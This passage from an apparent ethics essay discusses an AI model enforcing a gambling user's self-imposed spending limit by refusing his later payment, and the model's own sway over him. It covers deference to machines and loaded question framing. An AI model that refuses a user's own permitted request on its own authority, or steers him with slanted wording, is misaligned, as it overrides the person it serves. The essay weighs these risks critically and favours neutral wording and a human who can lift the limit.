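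The limit also may not work very well, because Martin can use his bank's app, or another assistant that never received Monday's instruction. Sugden predicted that a market which sells restraints will also sell ways of escaping them. Making the limit harder to escape would mean freezing his card, locking his savings or changing a password, and Martin didn't ask for any of these on Monday. Such measures can also do serious harm, because a frozen card stops him from buying food as well as from betting. A bank is better placed to impose them than an assistant acting on a chat message, if it offers them with written terms, a complaints procedure and staff who can reverse a mistake.

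Even a refusal is severe for people who can't manage without the assistant. If Martin were blind and his bank offered no other accessible way to pay, the assistant would decide what he could do with his money by refusing. In that case, the limit should come with another way to pay or a person who can lift it.

**The system's own influence.** Martin's assistant, unlike Odysseus's sailors, may talk to him every day between Monday and Friday. It may even have suggested the limit, whereas Gergel and Owen wanted the idea of a self-binding directive to come mainly from the patient. People may defer to an assistant as readily as to a doctor. Lang cites evidence that people give machines unwarranted authority, and expects the risk to be greatest for impressionable or isolated users.

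The way a question is asked can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's stated preferences shifted with the wording and order of the questions, or with whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. Martin would probably answer "Do you want to throw away another £200?" differently from "Shall I send your £200 now?" The supporters in the London pilot recorded patients' own words. The assistant could similarly show Martin his message from Monday, with the reason he gave, and offer in equally plain words to keep the limit or lift it.
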